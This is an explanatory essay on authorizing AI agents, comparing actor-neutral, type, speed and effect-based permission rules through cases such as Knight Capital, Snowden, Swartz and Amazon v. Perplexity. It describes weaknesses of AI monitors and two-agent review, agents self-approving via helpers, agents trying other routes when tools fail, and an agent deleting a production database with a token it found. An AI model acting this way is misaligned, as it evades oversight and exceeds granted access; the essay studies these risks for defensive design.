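Requiring two people to approve an action, such as a clerk and a manager who issue a cheque together, protects a company less if AI agents replace both people and make the same mistakes.

If each reviewer misses a fraction *p* of bad requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad requests get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, and if the correlation is perfect, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

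*AI Security Priorities*, an agenda led by researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular, argues that approval by two parties works because they know different things and make largely unrelated errors. Two agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, and the same malicious text may mislead both. For example, a second support agent that reads the same mistaken instruction as the first is unlikely to object. The agenda, which drew on an expert workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists, gives this risk of shared errors as a reason for new permission systems. It ranks permission frameworks for agents third in importance among its priorities.

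Models share errors in other kinds of work besides forecasting:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI grader, including products from different companies, tended to make mistakes on the same items.

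Errors are harder to catch by majority vote than by two-party approval, in which either reviewer can stop a request. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a rule that let any single model reject an answer would have caught most wrong answers but also rejected many right ones.

The second reviewer must also be outside the first one's control. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that letting agents approve one another's requests can turn into self-approval. For example, an agent could start a helper and ask it for approval.

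A more accurate model may be a less independent reviewer, given the overlap in errors that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found. Giving the reviewer different information can help. Anthropic's automated check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so neither a persuasive but wrong explanation nor a malicious instruction in a document can influence the check. In Anthropic's tests, the check did worse when it also saw that material.

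*AI Security Priorities* recommends human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended over relying mainly on agents to review each other. Some of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper also warns that human reviewers get tired and approve requests out of habit, so its recommendation of human review depends on keeping the number of requests small. For longer tasks, it suggests letting agents take provisional steps that the system can reverse if a person later rejects them.

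Anthropic's experiment shows that an inattentive human reviewer may add little to an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. They would have blocked about 16 if they had done as well on those commands as on the whole set. The commands that the software missed were probably also harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

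## Did faster tools change what a permission meant before AI agents?

Long before companies had AI agents, ordinary software was doing more with permissions designed for people than a person could. A program that follows fixed instructions can send orders or copy files far faster than the person whose access it uses. Because such programs make no choices of their own, their failures show the harm that speed and volume can cause without AI.

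### Stock orders under a broker's name

By 2010, some US brokers were letting customers send orders straight to a stock exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks along the way. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them. A company is in a similar position when a worker lets an AI agent use their login.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worried about how fast such orders could pile up. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. This calculation uses the damage formula from earlier, with the value of the orders in place of the loss.

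The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which took effect in 2011. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's automated controls must reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, either for the customer's total or for the broker's own. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) allows brokers to check for mistakes in single orders or "over a short period of time", and requires them to check for duplicates. Unlike a decision based on an access matrix, whether an order is accepted therefore depends on what the trader has already done.

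Several details resemble the budgets now proposed for agents. Brokers must count orders as soon as they enter them, before knowing which will lead to trades, much as atomic reservation sets money aside before a payment. They may count an order at less than its full value if a tested model shows that many such orders never lead to a trade. A broker can also split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer has used less at another. This keeps the total within $1 million, though it may block an order that would fit within the overall limit.

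### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when software failed at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped that code once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest the unused code.

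In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, and on the eighth server that setting still switched on the old code. When customers' orders arrived there on 1 August, the old code kept sending orders to fill them after they were complete.

In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

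Knight had permission to trade on these exchanges, though many of its accidental sales broke separate rules on selling borrowed shares. A clerk who misunderstood an instruction and re-entered an order every ten seconds would have sent 270 orders in 45 minutes. A slower actor with the same permission would have done far less harm, so Knight passes the test used earlier for AI incidents and is a clearer example of damage from speed than any of them.

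Knight's staff had several chances to step in. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the damage worse.

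The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Only an automatic check could have reacted that quickly, though it might also have blocked some legitimate trading, because the account held other positions.

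Speed determined how much Knight lost, but it didn't cause the mistake. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the mistake. Knight paid $12 million and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Some brokers have followed the rule poorly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or lacked adequate procedures for returning temporarily raised limits to normal. Others relied on separate controls and didn't add up a customer's activity across them. A company with a fleet of agents could easily make the same mistakes.

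### Snowden's downloads

Reading can also become more dangerous when software does it. Edward Snowden was a contractor for the US National Security Agency, where systems administrators' work included moving large numbers of files between servers. In 2013 he gave classified documents to journalists.

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The committee did not directly interview Snowden or his NSA co-workers, and relied heavily on intelligence officials. According to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016), Snowden and other critics strongly deny the review's conclusions. Many of those conclusions concern Snowden's motives and character, which matter less here than how he copied the files.

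According to the committee, Snowden began with two ordinary download programs, wget and DownThemAll, which were available on the NSA's classified networks for administrators' legitimate work. Each program takes a list of addresses and downloads every file on it. If the pages had consecutive numbers, he could write a short script to generate the list, and none of this required advanced computer skills.

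The committee estimates that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents by all methods. A person saving one document a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than twelve years to copy that many. Snowden left for Hong Kong about ten months after the mass downloads began.

The NSA's monitoring raised no alarm about how much Snowden copied, because large transfers were part of his job. This is the weakness of behavioural baselines described in the previous section, and here no AI agent was involved. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job and kept copying.

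The episode involved more than fast use of proper access. The committee alleges that Snowden searched colleagues' personal drives, which the job didn't require, and persuaded several colleagues to share their credentials. This wider access increased the amount of data available to copy, while the download programs made the copying faster. Even for ordinary downloads, policy allowed Snowden to move large amounts of data within the network, but not to take it out to disclose it.

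The House Intelligence Committee named three changes that would have greatly reduced the number of files or stopped Snowden completely:

- automatic detection of malicious use of download tools
- disabling removable storage on the computers of staff who didn't need it
- requiring two people for any transfer to removable storage

Only the first is aimed at bulk downloading. The other two would have made it harder to take out even a single file. The NSA also planned to reduce the number of people with administrator powers, but the Defense Department's inspector general found in August 2016 that it had not done so effectively.

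### Swartz and the JSTOR archive

In the autumn of 2010, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz connected a laptop to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network. Over the following months, a script on the laptop downloaded more than four million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. MIT let visitors use its network, and people on it could open JSTOR articles individually.

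JSTOR's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, so the permission limited speed on paper, but the software still delivered articles to the script. When JSTOR blocked the laptop's network address, Swartz switched to another. JSTOR blocked more addresses, and in October it cut off all of MIT for several days. Because the blocks applied to addresses rather than to Swartz himself, readers who had followed the terms lost access, while he found a way back. He later plugged the laptop directly into network equipment in a basement closet.

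Federal prosecutors charged Swartz with wire fraud and computer crimes, including unauthorized access. They pointed to the changed addresses and the hidden laptop as evidence that he knew the access was forbidden. Swartz's supporters pointed to MIT's open network and to JSTOR's agreement to serve the network's users. Swartz died in January 2013, before the trial, and the prosecutors dropped the case. No court decided whether downloading the articles in bulk was unauthorized when reading each one was allowed.

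### When small disclosures add up

The US Supreme Court has twice treated a large collection of information as different from its parts. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked for the FBI's criminal history record of a man whose family business had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI held such records on more than 24 million people. Much of the information in these records was already public in the files of courts and local police stations.

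The Court ruled that the FBI didn't have to release the record. Finding the same facts in the original files would have meant searching across the country, which few people would bother to do. The Court called the protection this effort provided "practical obscurity". It was an unwritten limit, like those on the support worker, and a computerised summary removed it. Because the FBI had already collected the facts, even one slow reader could have learned them all from a single disclosure, so the ruling didn't depend on how fast the journalists could read.

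*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned location records that had accumulated over time. Officials investigating a series of robberies obtained phone company records that placed Timothy Carpenter's phone at 12,898 points over 127 days. They had a court order, but not a warrant, which requires stronger evidence. Under earlier decisions, people generally had no constitutional privacy interest in records they shared with a business, and police could follow a car on public roads without a warrant.

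The Court held, by five votes to four, that the police generally need a warrant for such records. One of its reasons was that following a suspect for months had once been too difficult and costly to do often. Phone records made it cheap, and also let the police trace the past movements of people they hadn't suspected at the time. The recorded locations could together reveal a person's family, political and religious life, even though each one showed little.

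The ruling also shows how hard it is to turn this idea into a numerical limit. The Court said that seven days of location records were enough to require a warrant, but didn't decide whether fewer would be. In a dissent, Justice Gorsuch asked what separated seven days of one person's records from a download of everyone's. An administrator who sets a monthly limit on customer records has a similar problem, because there is no single record at which acceptable reading becomes surveillance.

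Both rulings support the view that the effort needed to use information can help protect it. *Reporters Committee* interpreted an exception to a law on government records, and *Carpenter* limited searches by the government, so neither sets rules for how a company designs its permissions.

### Van Buren and the open gate

The Court took a different approach to authorization in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. Department policy forbade this, but his login gave him access to the database. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed authorized access to a computer.

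By six votes to three, the Court held that Van Buren hadn't done so. He was entitled to obtain licence plate information from that database, and his corrupt purpose didn't change this. The Court described the question as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. It warned that the prosecutors' reading could make criminals of millions of people who break workplace rules, for example by sending a personal email.

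This is close to the logic of the access matrix. If the support company's worker may read all 100,000 customer records, then by the same reasoning, reading them all in an hour probably isn't a crime under this law, even if the employer's policy forbids it. But *Van Buren* involved one search and a dispute about purpose, so the Court had no reason to consider volume. The Court also left open whether a gate must be technical or could be a rule in a contract or policy. A daily limit of 200 records looks much more like a closed gate when software enforces it than when it is only written in a staff handbook.

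*Van Buren* doesn't contradict the two privacy rulings, since it decided only what one criminal law covers. The sergeant could still lose his job or face other charges. A company can treat bulk reading as misuse even if it isn't unauthorized access under that law.

### What carries over to AI agents

Most of what went wrong at Knight could happen with agents. The support company's deletion agent and Knight's router both turn one mistake into thousands of actions before anyone can respond. The market access rule's main remedies would suit both: a shared total, a check before each action, and controls that the fast actor can't change. But these remedies are easier to apply to trading, because a stock order includes its size and usually its price, while a request to read a customer record doesn't include an estimate of the harm it could do.

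The Snowden and Swartz cases also differ from those involving agents because a person chose the target and decided to use a script. Both men could have been deterred, and both later faced prosecution. At Knight, nobody chose to send millions of orders, and the router had no goal and couldn't look for a way around something that blocked it.

An agent can combine the speed of Knight's router with some of Swartz's ability to adapt. Swartz got around JSTOR's blocks for weeks by finding new ways to connect. The agents in the earlier tool experiments also tried other routes when their standard tools failed, without a person suggesting it. A limit that would have stopped Knight's router may therefore fail to stop an agent if the limit covers only one of several routes to the same records.

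Agents may also act together in ways that separate limits don't prevent. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, warn in their letter *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* that AI agents with similar training could make similar trades at the same time and make markets less stable. The market access rule limits each broker and each customer, so a hundred firms' agents could all stay within their limits and still sell at the same time. Conventional trading programs can follow one another too.

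### Why a rule only for AI would miss these cases

A rule that limited only AI agents would not have covered Knight's router, Snowden's download tools or Swartz's script, because none of them contained an AI agent. It would also be easy to avoid, since an agent can write an ordinary script to do the deleting, and a person can write the same script without an agent.

The SEC applied its market access rule to all access by brokers, including their own trading and orders they handled for customers in the traditional way. Some firms had argued that the rule should cover only customers who reached the exchanges without any checks, because other kinds of trading were less risky. The SEC reasoned that computer faults and human mistakes could occur with any kind of access. One of its examples is a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

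Under the same rule, the SEC expected a broker that serves small investors to choose different controls from one that serves high-speed traders. It also expected brokers to consider each customer's finances and trading patterns when setting credit limits. The support company could similarly require a deletion limit for every login, whether a person or software uses it, and set the number according to the work. A limit of 200 deletions a minute would rarely affect a worker but would stop a runaway script within seconds, whether an agent or a colleague had started it.

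## Should authorization depend on how fast the actor is?

A deletion limit on every login applies equally to a worker, a script and an agent. Some security specialists think agents need their own rules. Others would base the rules on the actor's speed, and a third group would limit the total effect on the records, regardless of who or what caused it.

### The same permission for everyone

On the actor-neutral view, a permission should mean the same thing no matter who or what holds it. Amazon took this position on the Kiro outage when it said that any developer tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. If an agent can do serious damage with access its job doesn't require, a person with that access can too, so the problem is the excess access.

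The best argument for this view is that a company never fully controls who uses a login. Even before the company had any agents, a thief who stole the support worker's password could have run a script that deleted 20 records a second, erasing all 100,000 customer records in about 83 minutes. Narrowing the permission protects against the thief, the agent and a careless worker, and the company doesn't have to work out which of them is using the login.

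Even some people who want separate rules for agents accept part of this. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation treats an agent as one more client application and finds that existing login standards work well for agents that operate within one organisation while their user is present.

It is hard to decide which access is excessive when an agent chooses its plan after it receives the permission and may change that plan halfway through. Suppose the agent could write a report locally or by sending records to an outside service. Wei and Xiong point out that an administrator who grants only the access the outside service requires has granted nothing unnecessary for that plan, even though the task never required sending the records anywhere.

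### Separate rights for agents

In their white paper, South and colleagues want agents to have their own identities, partly for a reason that has little to do with speed. A person who clicks "delete" leaves a clear record of a decision, but an agent may receive a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction, or a long email thread forwarded with a request to deal with it. The agent has to infer both the task and the limits of its authority, and a slow agent can misread the thread as easily as a fast one.

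Some AI companies have moved in a similar direction. According to Wei and Xiong, OpenAI's guidance for businesses requires agents to be identifiable actors whose authority covers only their task. Google DeepMind's plan treats potentially misaligned agents as insider threats, like employees who might turn against their employer. It adjusts detection and response to an agent's capability. Under such a plan, a slow but very capable agent could get closer attention than a fast, simple one.

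A rule for agents works only if the system can recognise them. South warns that agents operating a web browser bypass the controls companies build into their programming interfaces. A single agent may also switch between working independently and acting for a user. On a website, it can look exactly like the customer whose login it uses.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US lawsuit is testing whether an AI agent acting for a customer also needs the website's permission. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, demanded that Perplexity stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's shopping sites. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

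In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts during the case. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she saw "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorization. On this reasoning, customers can't share their access with an agent if the site objects. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

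On 4 August, the appeals court vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
3. The customer's computer carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

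The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in *Van Buren*, or under a similar California law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

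This is close to the actor-neutral view, since the court treated the Assistant's shopping as the customer's own. But the judges limited their decision to these facts. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, but it doesn't list speed as a factor. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and makes one purchase a week might break the law, while a much faster one on the customer's laptop might not.

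The court also left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, asks whether Amazon could now take action against the customers themselves.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It warned about "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" and claimed that website owners are best placed to guard against them, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

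In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, adds that Amazon had just begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said Muse can't see users' passwords. Both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

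On these facts, and at this early stage of the case, a shopping agent doesn't need the site's own permission under the two hacking laws. Whether it needs permission under Amazon's terms of service is still undecided.

### Stricter credentials for fast actors

Parakhin would base authorization on speed, denying time-limited credentials to any autonomous system above the threshold mentioned earlier, about ten operations a second. The rule would cover Knight Capital's router as well as an AI agent, since the same delay in revocation can be harmless at one speed and disastrous at another.

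A program can easily stay under the threshold. At nine deletions a second, it could keep an ordinary one-hour token and delete 32,400 records in that hour.

Parakhin's own scheme also considers the type of work, not just speed. It uses immediate cancellation for financial operations, periodic checks for analytics, and credentials with a limited number of uses for fast programs. A slow payment agent would therefore get a different kind of credential from an equally slow analytics agent, because payment errors do more harm.

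One can also accept Parakhin's formula without having separate rules for fast actors. A worker who deletes one record every 30 seconds would take 25 minutes to use up a 50-use credential, and software could renew it without the worker noticing. If the support company gave everyone such credentials, it wouldn't have to measure anyone's speed or defend a threshold.

### Limits on effects

Wei and Xiong propose defining authority by its results: which data a task may read, who may receive it, what the task may change and how much it may spend. They write, "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." For instance, permission to use an email tool doesn't specify which emails it covers.

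They also explain how a sensible restriction goes unenforced. A manager decides that an agent may send one summary to Alice. The company then issues a credential that allows the agent to send email, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Every check succeeds, but none limits the agent to sending that one summary to Alice.

Their remedy is to give each tool an effect contract, a description of what a call will read, disclose, change or spend. Before each call, the system compares the contract with what the task allows. It has to check the contract again whenever the tool changes, because an update can alter what a tool does without altering its name. The limits apply to the whole task, so if the task allows one purchase, two agents can't each make one. Text that an agent reads can't widen the limits, so a document containing the words "also copy Bob" doesn't authorize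 the agent to email Bob.

Wei and Xiong designed this for agents, but a limit on results doesn't depend on who or what is acting. The company could apply it to the worker and the worker's scripts too.

Such limits would be hard to introduce. Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with their model and found none that covered all five of its parts. A server would also have to identify the caller to apply the right task's limit, and many servers don't. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Of the 7,973 servers reached, 41% offered tools without checking who was calling. All 119 servers tested that used OAuth, a standard for granting programs access, had at least one flaw.

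In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make a related argument that oversight should adapt to a task's risk, based on how serious a failure would be, how uncertain the outcome is, and whether anyone could reverse it. Executing a trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider calls for stricter control than drafting an email. They add that close monitoring costs money, so for some high-stakes tasks a person may be cheaper than an agent.

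### Five cases

To compare the approaches, imagine that the support company adopts one of these rules at a time:

- Actor-neutral: anyone in the support role may delete any customer record, but nobody has access the job doesn't need.
- By type: people keep that permission, while agents have their own identities and need a person's approval for each change.
- By tempo: anything that makes more than ten requests a second gets 50-use credentials, and everything else gets one-hour tokens.
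- By effect: all actors together may delete 200 records and disable 50 logins a day, and anything nobody can undo needs approval first.

| Case | Actor-neutral | By type | By tempo | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker runs a faulty script, 20 deletions a second | allows it | allows it | limits it only after revocation | stops it at 200 |
| One agent works at the worker's pace | allows it | needs a full-time reviewer | allows it | stops it at 200 a day |
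| A thousand such agents | allows them | needs 1,000 reviewers | treats each as slow | stops them at 200 in total |
| A security agent must disable 500 stolen logins | allows it | takes over four hours | allows it, with renewals | stops it at 50 |
| One call deletes the production database | stops it only if the job doesn't need that power | misses a borrowed credential | allows it | asks first, if it recognises the effect |

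The rule based on actor type doesn't restrict the faulty script, because the script uses a person's login. The script counts as fast under the tempo rule, but that rule's 50-use credential doesn't stop it until somebody revokes the permission.

For the slow agent, the rule by type is too strict. The agent makes a deletion every 30 seconds and each review takes 30 seconds, so the agent saves the reviewer no time. The actor-neutral and tempo rules are too lenient if the agent receives a wrong instruction at 5 p.m. on a Friday, because by 9 a.m. on Monday it would have deleted 7,680 records without ever exceeding a person's pace. The limit on effects would hold the loss to 800 records over those four calendar days, but it would also interrupt the agent every day that more than 200 customers really wanted to leave.

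The tempo rule fails against a thousand slow agents. Each one works at one three-hundredth of Parakhin's threshold, but together they delete 33 records a second and could empty the database in 50 minutes. If the rule measured their combined speed, each agent would have to hold a 50-use credential, but together those credentials could still allow 50,000 deletions after the company revoked the agents' access.

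In the security agent's case, the harm comes from delaying or limiting it. Suppose an intruder is using 500 stolen logins to copy 100,000 customer records, with each login copying one record a second. The intruder will have them all in 200 seconds. At 30 seconds per approval, approving each of the 500 shutoffs separately would take more than four hours. Even a single approval for the whole plan would give the intruder time to copy 15,000 records. A limit of 50 disabled logins, which might be generous on an ordinary day, would leave the intruder with 450.

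The company could set a larger emergency allowance in advance for disabling logins, since it can restore them afterwards. But an attacker who deceived the security agent could then use that allowance to lock out 500 employees. The actor-neutral rule gives the right answer during a real attack but doesn't protect the company when someone tricks the agent into responding to a fake one.

The deletion at PocketOS illustrates the last case. The actor-neutral rule works there because the task didn't require the power to delete a volume. A rule based on actor type could have failed even if the company had given its agent a separate, restricted identity, because the agent used a token it had found. A limit on effects requires an accurate description of what the call would do. PocketOS's newer backups were on the volume the agent deleted, so a contract that listed the volume but not the backups would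 have understated the loss.

Limits on effects work best in the cases about volume, where software can count the harm as it accumulates. Cases about ambiguous instructions or malicious text would better support separate rules for agents.

### Does speed matter only because nobody can step in?

Speed may be a rough proxy for the more basic question of whether anyone can intervene before the harm is complete. A program that deletes a thousand records a second does no lasting harm if somebody can restore them all the next morning, but a single email disclosing the same records does lasting harm even if the sender works slowly.

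The damage formula can be turned into a rule about this:

highest safe rate = tolerable loss ÷ (exposure window × average loss per action)

Suppose the support company can tolerate losing 200 records. During the day, its staff take 15 minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, so all actors together can safely delete about 13 records a minute. If nobody is watching from five in the afternoon until nine the next morning, the safe rate falls to about 12 an hour. Over a weekend, it falls to about three an hour. The limit depends on the company's staffing and applies equally to a worker, a script and a fleet of agents.

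With an undo option, a deletion isn't final until the option expires. A 48-hour delay like Railway's might be too short for the support company, because a record deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday would be permanently gone at 5 p.m. on Sunday, when the office is empty. A 72-hour delay would last until Monday afternoon.

Limiting the rate of disclosures isn't enough, because even one can be more than the company will accept. The company can instead require approval for outgoing messages or hold them in a queue for 15 minutes. The queue gives staff time to stop a message, which they can't do once the recipient has it.

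A company could therefore require every actor to get prior approval for any action that nobody could stop or reverse before the loss exceeded a set amount. It is hard to know how quickly staff would respond, but the company could run a drill in which an agent deletes dummy records, and time how long staff take to notice and shut off its access. Assuming a response time without testing it would be risky, because people who are able to intervene often don't, as Anthropic's experiment with approval requests showed.

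The time an error can go unnoticed also depends on how many agents each person supervises. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, and ask how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. If checking an agent takes three minutes, a supervisor can check each of 20 agents once an hour. An agent that starts wrongly deleting a record every 30 seconds just after its check makes 120 wrong deletions before its next check. With a thousand agents, a full round takes 50 hours of checking, and the same agent makes at least 6,000 wrong deletions. Giving a supervisor more agents can therefore make each agent more dangerous, even if none of them works faster.

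Another agent could intervene instead, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. When one agent passes a job to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding can be passed down the whole chain. They want agents to recognise when an apparently safe request is ambiguous, and to challenge it or ask a person. They note that a model's tendency to follow instructions may make it less likely to do so.

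Speed affects risk in ways besides limiting the chance to intervene. The rapid restarts described earlier cause an outage at once, and an agent that attempts more tasks than a person has more chances to make a mistake. But when a security agent has 200 seconds to stop a theft, waiting for a person is the more harmful choice, so the rule would also have to account for the harm caused by delay.

### What official guidance covers

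Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The article doesn't specify how quickly the stop must work or how many systems one person may oversee. Yue, for example, could stop OpenClaw at the computer but not from a phone. The legal category "high-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that deletes customer records would probably fall outside it.

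OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through connected agents, in its top ten for agentic applications. The list has no separate entry for speed or the number of agents. OWASP's list for language model applications does recommend rate limits, because they allow more time to detect unwanted actions through monitoring before serious damage occurs. This treats speed as a problem because it leaves less time to intervene, but OWASP doesn't suggest a specific rate.

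US government work has concentrated on identity. According to Wei and Xiong, a NIST centre has opened a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and a National Security Agency report on MCP lists authentication and authorization as the protocol's open gaps. They find that this guidance and that from OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the same problem and recommend several layers of defence, but in their view none of it defines authority precisely enough to check whether a system complies.
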